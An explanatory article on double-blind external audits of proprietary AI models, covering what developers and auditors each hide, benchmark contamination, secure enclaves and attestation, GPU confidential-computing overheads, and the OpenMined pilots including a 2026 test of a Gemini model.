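# Privacy-preserving external audits of proprietary AI models

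## What is a privacy-preserving external audit, and what problem does it solve?

A privacy-preserving external audit is a test of a company's AI model by an outside party, in which the company (the developer) doesn't have to reveal its model and the outside party (the auditor) doesn't have to reveal its test questions. Researchers call the test a double-blind evaluation if the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions. An auditor may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a commercial firm. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for research on other people's private data, ran a first small trial in 2024, and in 2026 it took part in a test of one of Google's commercial Gemini models.

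A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference, and it requires both the weights and code that specifies the architecture, meaning how the numbers combine. Anyone who has both can use the model freely, with or without the developer's safeguards. Developers of proprietary models therefore keep the weights on servers they control and offer access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text, called the prompt, over the internet, and the developer's servers run inference and send back the output. Other developers publish their weights, so an auditor can download the model and test it in private, and the problem does not arise.

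Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some other signals, typically the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). White-box access lets the auditor work with the model's internals: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on a given input) and the gradients, which show how the result would change if each weight changed slightly. An ordinary API gives black-box access, sometimes with token probabilities.

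### What each side hides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer and an auditor might each want to hide, and what each might need from the other. The table draws on that list, though not every row applies to every audit.

| Who hides it | What | Why | What the other side would use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
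| Developer | Weights and other internals | A thief would have the model; governments also worry about misuse | Methods that read or probe the internals |
| Developer | Architecture, inference code, sampling procedure | Rivals could copy the efficiency gains | Explaining why the model behaves as it does |
| Developer | Training data | Cost, users' personal data, exposure to copyright claims | Telling reasoning from recall |
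| Developer | Safeguards, and model versions without them | A leak would help people get round the safeguards | Measuring the most the model can do |
| Auditor | Test questions | They could end up in training data; some touch on national security | Checking that the auditor stays within agreed bounds |
| Auditor | Metrics, grading rubrics, methods | A developer could tune the model to the measure | Helping the auditor to test better |

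Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger in the last row with an example from the car industry. Volkswagen installed software in certain cars that detected the official US emissions test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs precisely matched the parameters of the official procedure. When the car was not being tested, the software weakened the emission controls. An AI developer would not need such elaborate detection, because it usually knows which tests are under way and controls the system throughout.

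The same paper defines the conflict in terms of sets. $P_D$ is the information the developer wants to keep from the auditor, and $R_A$ is the information the auditor requires from the developer. Likewise, $P_A$ is what the auditor wants to keep from the developer, and $R_D$ is what the developer requires from the auditor. There is a privacy problem if either $P_D \cap R_A$ or $P_A \cap R_D$ is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem if both are. Information here includes assurances as well as facts and files. For example, a developer seldom needs to read an auditor's questions, but it does want assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreement. The obvious way to check is to watch the auditor, which exposes the questions.

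### The bind

An auditor who tests through the developer's API sends every question to the developer in readable form. The alternative is to ask for the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that some auditors receive weights for high-stakes work, but that these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees. To their knowledge, no outside auditor has ever received the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) so that a benchmark could stay secret. Many of them work at Google or OpenMined, so they know the practice firsthand but also have an interest in the remedy they propose.

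Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list the usual intermediate arrangements: long legal agreements, visits to a secure facility, and tight limits on the questions an outsider may ask. Research teams have completed studies this way, but the approach scales badly.

The two sides also bargain from unequal positions. Where audits are voluntary, a developer who dislikes an auditor's terms can refuse the audit. Bucknall and colleagues think this explains why developers' secrets get strict protection while auditors often get no solid guarantee. They add that a badly drafted legal duty to allow audits could favor auditors instead and put the model weights at risk.

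### Promises not to look

In practice, auditors rely on contracts and on zero data retention, a developer's promise not to store the prompts it receives or the answers it returns. Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every developer whose model it tests on ARC-AGI, a well-known series of reasoning puzzles. The foundation still acknowledges the possibility of "limited leakage over time", so it calls the puzzles it sends to commercial APIs "semi-private". It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between scores on the published and semi-private puzzles for signs of exposure. A separate private set stays with a few trusted parties, so the leading commercial models are not tested on the puzzles least likely to have leaked. In ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and private sets each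 hold 120 tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Zero retention has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, an outsider cannot easily check it. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether developers extend the option to auditors at all, or whether anyone could verify that they honour it. Second, a developer can withdraw it, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* introduced a 30-day retention period, starting on 9 June 2026, for prompts and outputs on the company's most capable models. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated,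 although Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data.

The company relaxed its policy on 1 September, introducing protections for enterprise customers that it described as equivalent to zero retention (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In November, Bonifacic reported that these customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). All of this concerns commercial customers, and an auditor may have separate terms. But the developer's safety argument applies especially to auditors, because a test for dangerous capabilities looks a lot like misuse from the server's side.

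### Does leakage matter?

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, enter a model's training data and inflate its score. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of it in 31 open models, using two standard collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Developers may train on the training portion of each collection but should not train on the test portion. The researchers cut off each problem and its solution at several points and checked whether the model could supply the exact next few tokens, then did the same with paraphrased versions. If a model did much worse on the paraphrases, and the drop was larger for the training portion than for the test portion, the training portion was probably in its training data.

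About half of the models showed such signs. For many, the team also saw possible leaks of test problems. For example, a small model called Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every sampled passage in 25 problems from the MATH test portion. Trask and colleagues cite this work as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the models, but this overstates the result, because that figure mainly concerns training portions. The comparison can also fail to distinguish a model that has seen both portions from one that has seen neither.

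In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a leaked test set raises a model's score. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems. Up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around a hundred copies, they rose sharply to the maximum. The gain came entirely from memorisation. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which at this size solve almost none of the problems.

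For an auditor, these results probably mean that one accidental leak does modest harm, but that a developer who deliberately trained on the audit questions could make the score worthless. Ten copies is far more than one careless log file would contribute, and further training on fresh text diluted the effect. However, a single copy lowered most models' prediction error on the test text below the minimum the team had estimated for clean training with unlimited computing power, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model had only 344 million weights, so the threshold of a hundred copies can't be assumed to apply to a frontier system.

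Developers can also flatter their scores without seeing any questions in advance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 if one includes the site's leaderboard for image tasks. The site's rules let favoured developers publish the best result and withdraw the rest. Any measured score $\hat\beta_k$ contains some luck, so the best of several is biased upwards:

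$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

To see the effect in practice, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise, but their affiliation doesn't change the arithmetic that produces the bias.

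### What a solution has to provide

Keeping the questions secret would not have stopped anyone from picking the best of 27 variants. A workable audit therefore needs three properties: the model stays secret from the auditor, the test stays secret from the developer, and the result comes from running the agreed test on the agreed model. Trask and colleagues use "privacy" for the kind of protection in the first two and "veracity" for the third. In their example, veracity is lost when a computer operator pretends to run the program a customer asked for, but runs another and sends back false results.

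Secrecy makes an audit's result harder to verify because an auditor who isn't allowed to inspect the model can't directly tell which model produced the answers. The parties must also settle which model will be audited before anyone knows the score. Otherwise, the developer could still select a favorable result by choosing which model to submit.

Attempts to provide all this draw on two older ideas. Structured access means that a developer lets outsiders use a model through an interface whose limits it controls, rather than releasing the model or refusing access. An ordinary API is the simplest case. Structured transparency, a term from a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask and others, is broader. The parties agree on which information should reach whom, then build a system that lets nothing else through. OpenMined's basic workflow, as Beers and Toner describe it, follows this pattern. A researcher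 remotely proposes a question, the developer approves it, and the researcher receives the answer but learns nothing else about the AI system.

In that workflow the developer reads the question, which is the main complaint Bucknall and colleagues make in their position paper. They argue that an audit cannot be fully effective unless it protects both sides, and that nearly all existing proposals protect only the developer. Even designs that use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing it, assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

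"Necessary" may be too strong, because an auditor who can afford to write new questions for every audit loses little when the old ones leak. The ARC Prize Foundation's yearly replacements are a step in that direction. The argument is strongest for questions that are expensive to write or that nobody should circulate, such as detailed questions about weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they cannot see. They find this compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit auditors, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. The second is that developers know their models best and could help. Anthropic wrote in 2023, after the testing group now called METR had audited one of its models, that it could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if it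 had known more about the group's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the auditor more access and information, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. That is fair, but more access exposes more of the developer's secrets, which a privacy-preserving audit also needs to protect.

The least technical solution would be a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to find someone they trust with that access. A secure enclave is an attempt to do the intermediary's job with hardware. It is a sealed area inside a computer that even the machine's operator is not meant to read.

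## How does a secure enclave let two parties run a test that neither can fully see?

In an enclave audit, the model and the questions both go into the sealed area, a program that both sides have approved runs the test, and only the result they agreed to release comes out. Before sending anything, each side needs assurance that the machine's operator can't read the enclave's memory and that the enclave is running the software it approved. Chip makers designed enclaves to give these assurances to a single customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider whose computers it rents. Trask and colleagues extend the idea to audits, where the two parties using the enclave also distrust each other.

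### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application and had little memory. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One physical computer can host many virtual machines under a control program, the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that with an enclave, the hypervisor still allocates memory and devices but can read only encrypted data. The hypervisor can still detect which parts of memory the enclave uses, and when.

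The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Someone who obtained the chip's secrets or the manufacturer's certification keys could forge these signatures.

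The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates anew each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key sits in dedicated hardware that no software can read. Data written to disk is also encrypted, with keys that exist only in the protected memory. So in principle, a technician who removed the disk or read the memory chips would recover nothing useful.

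Encryption keeps the operator out, but it doesn't show which program is running inside. For that, the system measures each layer of software as it loads, by computing its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The firmware loads first, then the core of the operating system, the start-up programs and finally the application, and each layer measures the next before handing over control. In a common scheme, the chip combines the hashes into one running value. If $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer and $H$ is the hash function, the value after that layer is

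$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend this value but can't set it back, so a malicious layer cannot erase the record of its own loading.

The chip then signs an attestation report, which an outsider can check. In simplified form, the report is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, v, p, n).$$

Here $k$ is the chip's signing key, $m$ is the final measurement, and $v$ is the set of version numbers for the chip's firmware. The enclave generates a pair of keys when it starts, and $p$ is the public one. The nonce, $n$, is a random number that the user has just chosen and sent. Before releasing any data, the user checks the signature and the certificate, compares $m$ with the expected value, rejects firmware versions with known flaws, and confirms that the nonce matches the one sent.

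The nonce prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker who once broke into an enclave saves its report and presents it to new users indefinitely. The public key $p$ protects against an operator who shows the user a valid report from a real enclave but routes the data to another machine. Because the user's encrypted connection depends on $p$, only the enclave in the report can read the data.

The measurement has to cover everything that can affect the software's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a case where WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration files after the measurement. An insider could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation report still looked valid. WhatsApp fixed the problem before launch.

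### What a hash can show

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. For instance, if the operating system allowed remote login, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed its report. Enclaves therefore run cut-down operating systems with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and their designers remove or restrict the applications' outgoing connections.

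If the software is open source, users can read it and look for such features, but the chip measures the compiled program, the machine-readable file that a build process produces from the source. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for example because each contains its build time, so their hashes differ too. A user who sees an unfamiliar hash knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

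A reproducible build fixes every input, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts. Anyone can then compile the public source, get a file identical to the last bit, and calculate the measurement that the chip should report. If the chip reports that measurement, the user knows which source code is running. Every honest rebuilder gets the same value, so an auditor can leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts. Any one rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

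Full reproducibility is still unusual. According to Gloria Z, developers often rely instead on a trusted build service, which signs a statement that it built a given program from given source code. *Attestable Builds*, by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, proposes compiling the program inside an enclave, so that the link between source and program doesn't depend on trusting the machine that built it.

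The system used in the 2026 test of a Gemini model was not fully reproducible. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. However, each build takes private signing keys as inputs, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it exactly. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, so the auditors had to rely on the company whose model they were testing.

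The lowest layers, inside the processor itself, are closed source on both AMD and Intel chips. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already depend on the chip maker to vouch for the chip. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter them to target one victim. This is a good argument about cloud operators, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest chip maker.

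### Extending the protected area to the GPU

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU has its own memory, which the computer's central processor (CPU) does not protect, and the CPU normally blocks the GPU from reading an enclave's memory. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. NVIDIA has published few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the software and the hardware and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

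As the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its own firmware. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, runs inside the CPU enclave and negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. Both sides use this secret to derive the keys that protect later traffic. An H100 uses 44 keys, with different keys for different channels and directions. A hardware firewall then blocks the rest of the computer from the GPU's protected memory and from most of its control registers. When researchers scanned the registers from outside, 99.78% returned zero. About a thousand returned other values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what all of those registers do.

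The CPU enclave must also check that the GPU is genuine. Each GPU has its own burned-in key, with a chain of certificates leading back to NVIDIA. A program in the CPU enclave verifies this chain, checks with NVIDIA that none of the certificates has been revoked, and requests a signed report from the GPU. The report contains 64 measurements, which the program compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The GPU becomes available for work only if everything matches. The enclave can bundle the GPU's report with the CPU's so an outside party can check both.

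Weights and prompts then travel to the GPU through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The CPU enclave encrypts the data before placing it there. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it inside its protected memory and computes on it unencrypted. The GPU then encrypts the results and returns them by the same route. NVIDIA leaves the H100's own memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, and the company considers that package secure against everyday physical attack tools.

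### From one user to two

All this protects one user from the cloud provider. That user chose the software and owns all the data, so they don't have to guard against another party inside the enclave.

In an audit, the enclave has to protect data belonging to two owners, the developer and the auditor. Suppose the developer supplies the program that runs the test. The auditor checks the attestation report and finds that the chip is genuine, the memory is encrypted and the cloud provider can see nothing. The program could still send every question to the developer's servers, because the enclave protects whatever program it runs, even one that leaks data.

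In an everyday example from Gloria Z, someone runs an AI assistant in an enclave at Amazon and verifies that Amazon is running exactly the right code. The enclave works as intended and prevents Amazon from reading the prompts. But the assistant sends each prompt to Anthropic's API to get an answer, so Anthropic can read them.

An enclave can protect two users from each other only if both know what the program will do with their data and agree to it. In the classic millionaires' problem, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the source code and check that the attestation report matches it. Then each sends their balance over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

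This is an example of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Cryptographers can do this with mathematics alone, but a secure enclave relies mostly on hardware to keep the inputs private.

The result still reveals something. A millionaire with \$5 million who learns that the other is richer knows that the other has more than \$5 million. If he could repeat the comparison with invented balances, he could halve the range each time, and 20 comparisons would determine any balance below \$1 million to the dollar. The program therefore needs to stop after one comparison, or at least get both parties' consent before another. The same applies to an audit, where the answers to many harmless-looking questions can together reveal the model in detail.

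### When the code is secret too

In the millionaires' problem, both parties can read the whole program because only their balances are secret. In an audit, the developer's inference code and the auditor's grading code may be secret as well. If both are, each side has to let a program it can't read handle its data.

Trask and colleagues' solution starts from the fact that programs consist of functions, which consist of smaller functions, down to ones too simple to contain trade secrets. Inference code written in PyTorch or JAX, two open-source machine learning libraries, is largely a long series of calls to public functions that add or multiply arrays of numbers. The developer wants to hide which functions the code calls, in what order and with what settings.

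It is also fairly clear which library functions only calculate and which can communicate over a network. The developer can therefore redact sensitive parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. No function on the list may send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere that another process would send it from. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks the redacted parts against the list. The auditor reads the rest of the code and receives an attestation that the redacted parts passed.

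If the hidden code can call only functions that can't send data out, it can't send data out either. A sound checker must therefore rule out indirect calls to forbidden functions as well as direct ones. In Python, for example, a program can assemble a function's name from pieces of text while it runs, so a search for forbidden names would miss the call.

The auditor can redact its grading code in the same way, but this case is harder because the auditor is supposed to receive the output. Trask and colleagues therefore require that the functions on the auditor's list make no network calls and leak none of the developer's intellectual property. The second requirement is hard to guarantee function by function, because grading code that could read the weights could use ordinary arithmetic to copy some of them into the "score". The developer has to control which data the grading code can read and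 how much it can return. PySyft, OpenMined's software for running such projects, has a mechanism for this. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes how each submitted function can carry an input policy, which may tie it to particular assets, and an output policy governing the results.

An earlier academic paper, *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, presents DEFLECTION, a system for cases where a data owner wants assurance about a program whose owner won't reveal it. A checker inside the enclave examines the program, so the data owner never has to see it.

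Allow-listing limits where data can go. It doesn't establish that the hidden code runs the right model, or runs it in the usual way.

The Gemini test did not implement the full scheme. Google's inference code includes proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them all with open-source equivalents would take too much engineering work. This left some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against an allow-list. One of the auditors, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew this and accepted it. Allow-listing is a plausible design for hiding inference code, but the test provides no evidence that it works for the complete code of a commercial model.

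### The procedure in PySyft

PySyft handles the submission, approval and running of code from both sides. Suppose a developer wants an auditor to test an unreleased model on 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens. The audit would go through the seven steps that Trask and colleagues set out:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code. The auditor gathers its questions and grading code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
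2. One of them, say the auditor, rents a GPU enclave from a cloud provider and starts it with a suitable operating system, drivers and PySyft. As host, the auditor can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side uses its own copy of the PySyft client to request an attestation report, and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock assets. The developer might provide a fake model that accepts prompts and returns meaningless text in the right format, and the auditor might provide a few invented questions. Each can then write and debug its code without the real thing. If the model uses a standard interface, they can skip this step.
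5. Both sides upload their real assets and their code, with any redactions, to the enclave.
6. The enclave gives each side the other's redacted code, together with the result of the allow-list check. Each side reviews what it has received and sends its approval.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the auditor, the developer or both, as they agreed when submitting the code.

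OpenMined's 2024 trial also used mock assets, which *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes as entirely fabricated but with the same attributes and interfaces as the originals. A researcher could inspect the mocks, write an evaluation in Python and submit it with policies on how it would use the real assets. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which did no harm because the model was already public. Redaction is meant to deal with this exposure when the model is proprietary.

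In the sequence above, the weights and questions are already in the enclave while people review the code. Both sides depend on PySyft to run nothing without two approvals, so PySyft must be part of the software that the chip measures. They also depend on careful reviewers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) reports that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without proper isolation or any check for dangerous operations, though the Gemini test used a later version.

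Privacy also depends on who receives the results. A model's answers often repeat or paraphrase the questions, so a developer who received all 500 answers could reconstruct much of the test. The auditor might keep the answers and send the developer only a total score. But the developer may not want the auditor to take away 500 detailed answers about pathogens, and could ask for grading to happen inside the enclave.

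### What it costs in speed

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from running a model in an H100 enclave at less than 5%, citing a 2023 post by NVIDIA. According to the post, the GPU computes at its normal speed, and the delays come from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. All of that data must be encrypted, which limited the connection to roughly 4 gigabytes per second at the time. The slowdown therefore depends on how much data the two chips exchange.

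Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this on the B200, which belongs to the generation after the H100's. They ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, but their results are far from uniformly flattering to the technology:

| Set-up on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
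| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, modified software, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, modified software, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, modified software, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

Much of the difference comes from the way the CPU sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. In one test, standard software issued about 185 such instructions for each step of text generation. The expected delay is therefore

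$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}.$$

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test program, this cut the time per step from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times. Protection also forced the standard software in the table's first row to wait for each new token to be copied back from the GPU, when it would normally have started the next step during the copy.

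NVIDIA's own figures for another Blackwell model, the B300, fall in a similar range. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance in its subtitle but reports throughput losses of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length.

Some audit methods slow the model more because they interfere with these optimisations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs, which are of the same generation as the H100. Protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. The slowdown was 33% when a tool copied out the model's activations, mostly because the tool prevented the software from replaying recorded instructions.

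Even the worst of these figures is tolerable for a one-off audit. With a 39% loss of throughput, a test that would take ten hours on an unprotected machine would take a little over sixteen. The loss matters more to a company that wants to serve all its customers from enclaves. Loading the model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about half a minute to load instead of two seconds, but this happens only once per audit.

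### Models that need many GPUs

Model size is a more serious constraint. The Gemini test used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many GPUs. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

On H100-generation GPUs, the first software releases allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. A later mode supports several, but it encrypts only the connection between the CPU and the GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, so someone who can tap those connections might read or alter the data. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs.

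Encrypting NVLink reduced the speed of the joint operations that Asad and Grunseid tested by about 10% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small transfers. The effect on a model depends on how the software divides up the work. In one set-up, pairs of GPUs shared the calculations of the model's attention layers and had to combine their results at every layer. The slowdown grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, running on software that avoided this sharing, the slowdown fell from 11% to 2% as prompts lengthened.

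The overhead is lower for long answers because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. This is why the overhead in the table is so much higher for 256-token answers than for 2,048-token answers. A benchmark with long questions and one-word answers therefore has relatively high overhead.

Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a model with somewhat over a trillion weights at one byte per weight, a common compressed format, plus some working memory. A much larger model has to run across several machines. GPUs in separate machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but the enclave mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the GPU to its own CPU, then to the other machine's CPU, then to the second GPU, passing through the slow encrypted staging buffer at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the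 resulting delay. A new standard, TDISP, would bring network cards as well as GPUs into the protected area and restore the direct route, but their system did not yet support it. Trask and colleagues, who expect frontier models to grow beyond trillions of weights, name protected clusters of many machines as the next step for double-blind evaluation.

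## What have the pilots done, and what did they show?

Two trials have used the enclave procedure, both with OpenMined's PySyft. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed it with a public model and five rows of public test data. In 2026 two outside auditors tested one of Google's commercial Gemini models with questions they kept from Google. OpenMined had also worked on projects in which outsiders studied an organisation's private data remotely, without an enclave.

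### Remote audits without an enclave

One of these projects belonged to the Christchurch Call, a pact between governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. The project examined recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what a social media user sees next. Researchers want to know whether these algorithms lead people towards extremist material, but the records that could show this describe what individual users read and watched. Beers and Toner present the project as a case where outsiders could study a platform without receiving its data. Their account is friendly to the project. According to the acknowledgements in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Toner helped guide the software's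 development, and the Christchurch Call was an early supporter.

The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce brought a similar problem to the nonprofit OpenMined, and the two formed a partnership in 2023, shortly before the taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute contributed to two OpenMined projects in 2024, supplying documents for an audit of training data and hosting the questions for the first enclave trial.

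EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open language models, played the role of the developer in the training-data audit. It held more than 200,000 documents on its own servers, and an outside auditor had to find out whether they contained information about three biological agents. The agents were *Bacillus subtilis* (a common soil bacterium), the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which were relatively harmless substitutes for the pathogens that would matter in a real audit. Most of the documents were ordinary web text. The UK institute contributed a private data set with a lot of material about the three agents.

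The auditor used mock data to write and debug a search program. EleutherAI read the program, approved it and ran it on the real documents. It then inspected the results and released only a summary, so the auditor never saw the documents.

The program used TF-IDF, a standard measure of how strongly a document is associated with a word. In its usual form, the score of document $d$ for term $t$ is

$$\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}.$$

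Here $\mathrm{tf}$ is how often the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $\mathrm{df}$ is the number of documents that contain the term. A document therefore scores highly if it often uses a word that few other documents use. The results were mixed:

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the collection returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
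| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The counts behind these figures are small. For RSV, 0.03% of 200,000 documents is about 60, and at a precision of 0.11 only six or seven of those were relevant. A recall of 0.60 implies about eleven relevant documents in the whole collection. EleutherAI considers recall especially important because a large model can learn from a few loosely related documents. By that standard the search missed a large share of the relevant documents, but it did show whether the data contained the agents at all.

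The team could calculate precision and recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the auditor wouldn't know this, so if the search found nothing, the auditor couldn't tell whether the data set was clean or the search was bad. EleutherAI advises measuring the accuracy of the search on other data beforehand.

The audit protected only one side, because EleutherAI could read the auditor's code. The auditor also could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the code as written or used the promised documents. The team left that problem for future work. An enclave addresses part of it, since the chip's signed report shows which software is running.

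### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined published the first enclave trial in December 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft server, called a Datasite, to hold its own assets and control access to them. The enclave ran on a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA operated the services that checked the attestation reports, so neither Anthropic nor the institute was vouching for the enclave. Trask and colleagues point out in their account of the trial that anyone could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever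 does. The two organisations also had to change their firewall rules before the test so that the three machines could connect.

After a researcher submitted the test, staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. A shared log recorded every action in the project. The enclave collected the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the model on the questions, sent the results to the researcher who had started the test, and shut down. The team didn't implement grading, because other projects had already covered it.

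The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call together. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing the computation and agreeing to it. Trask and colleagues blame immature software for much of the machine time and attach little importance to that figure. Because the pilot used a small model and five rows of data, its machine time is almost no guide to how fast a real audit would run.

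The human time is more informative, but it is probably a low estimate, because no secrets were at risk, the code was simple, and everyone who had to approve it was available at once. The figure also appears to leave out the time spent setting up the servers and getting each organisation's permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had planned to judge the method partly by how long those permissions took, but they published only the time taken by the call.

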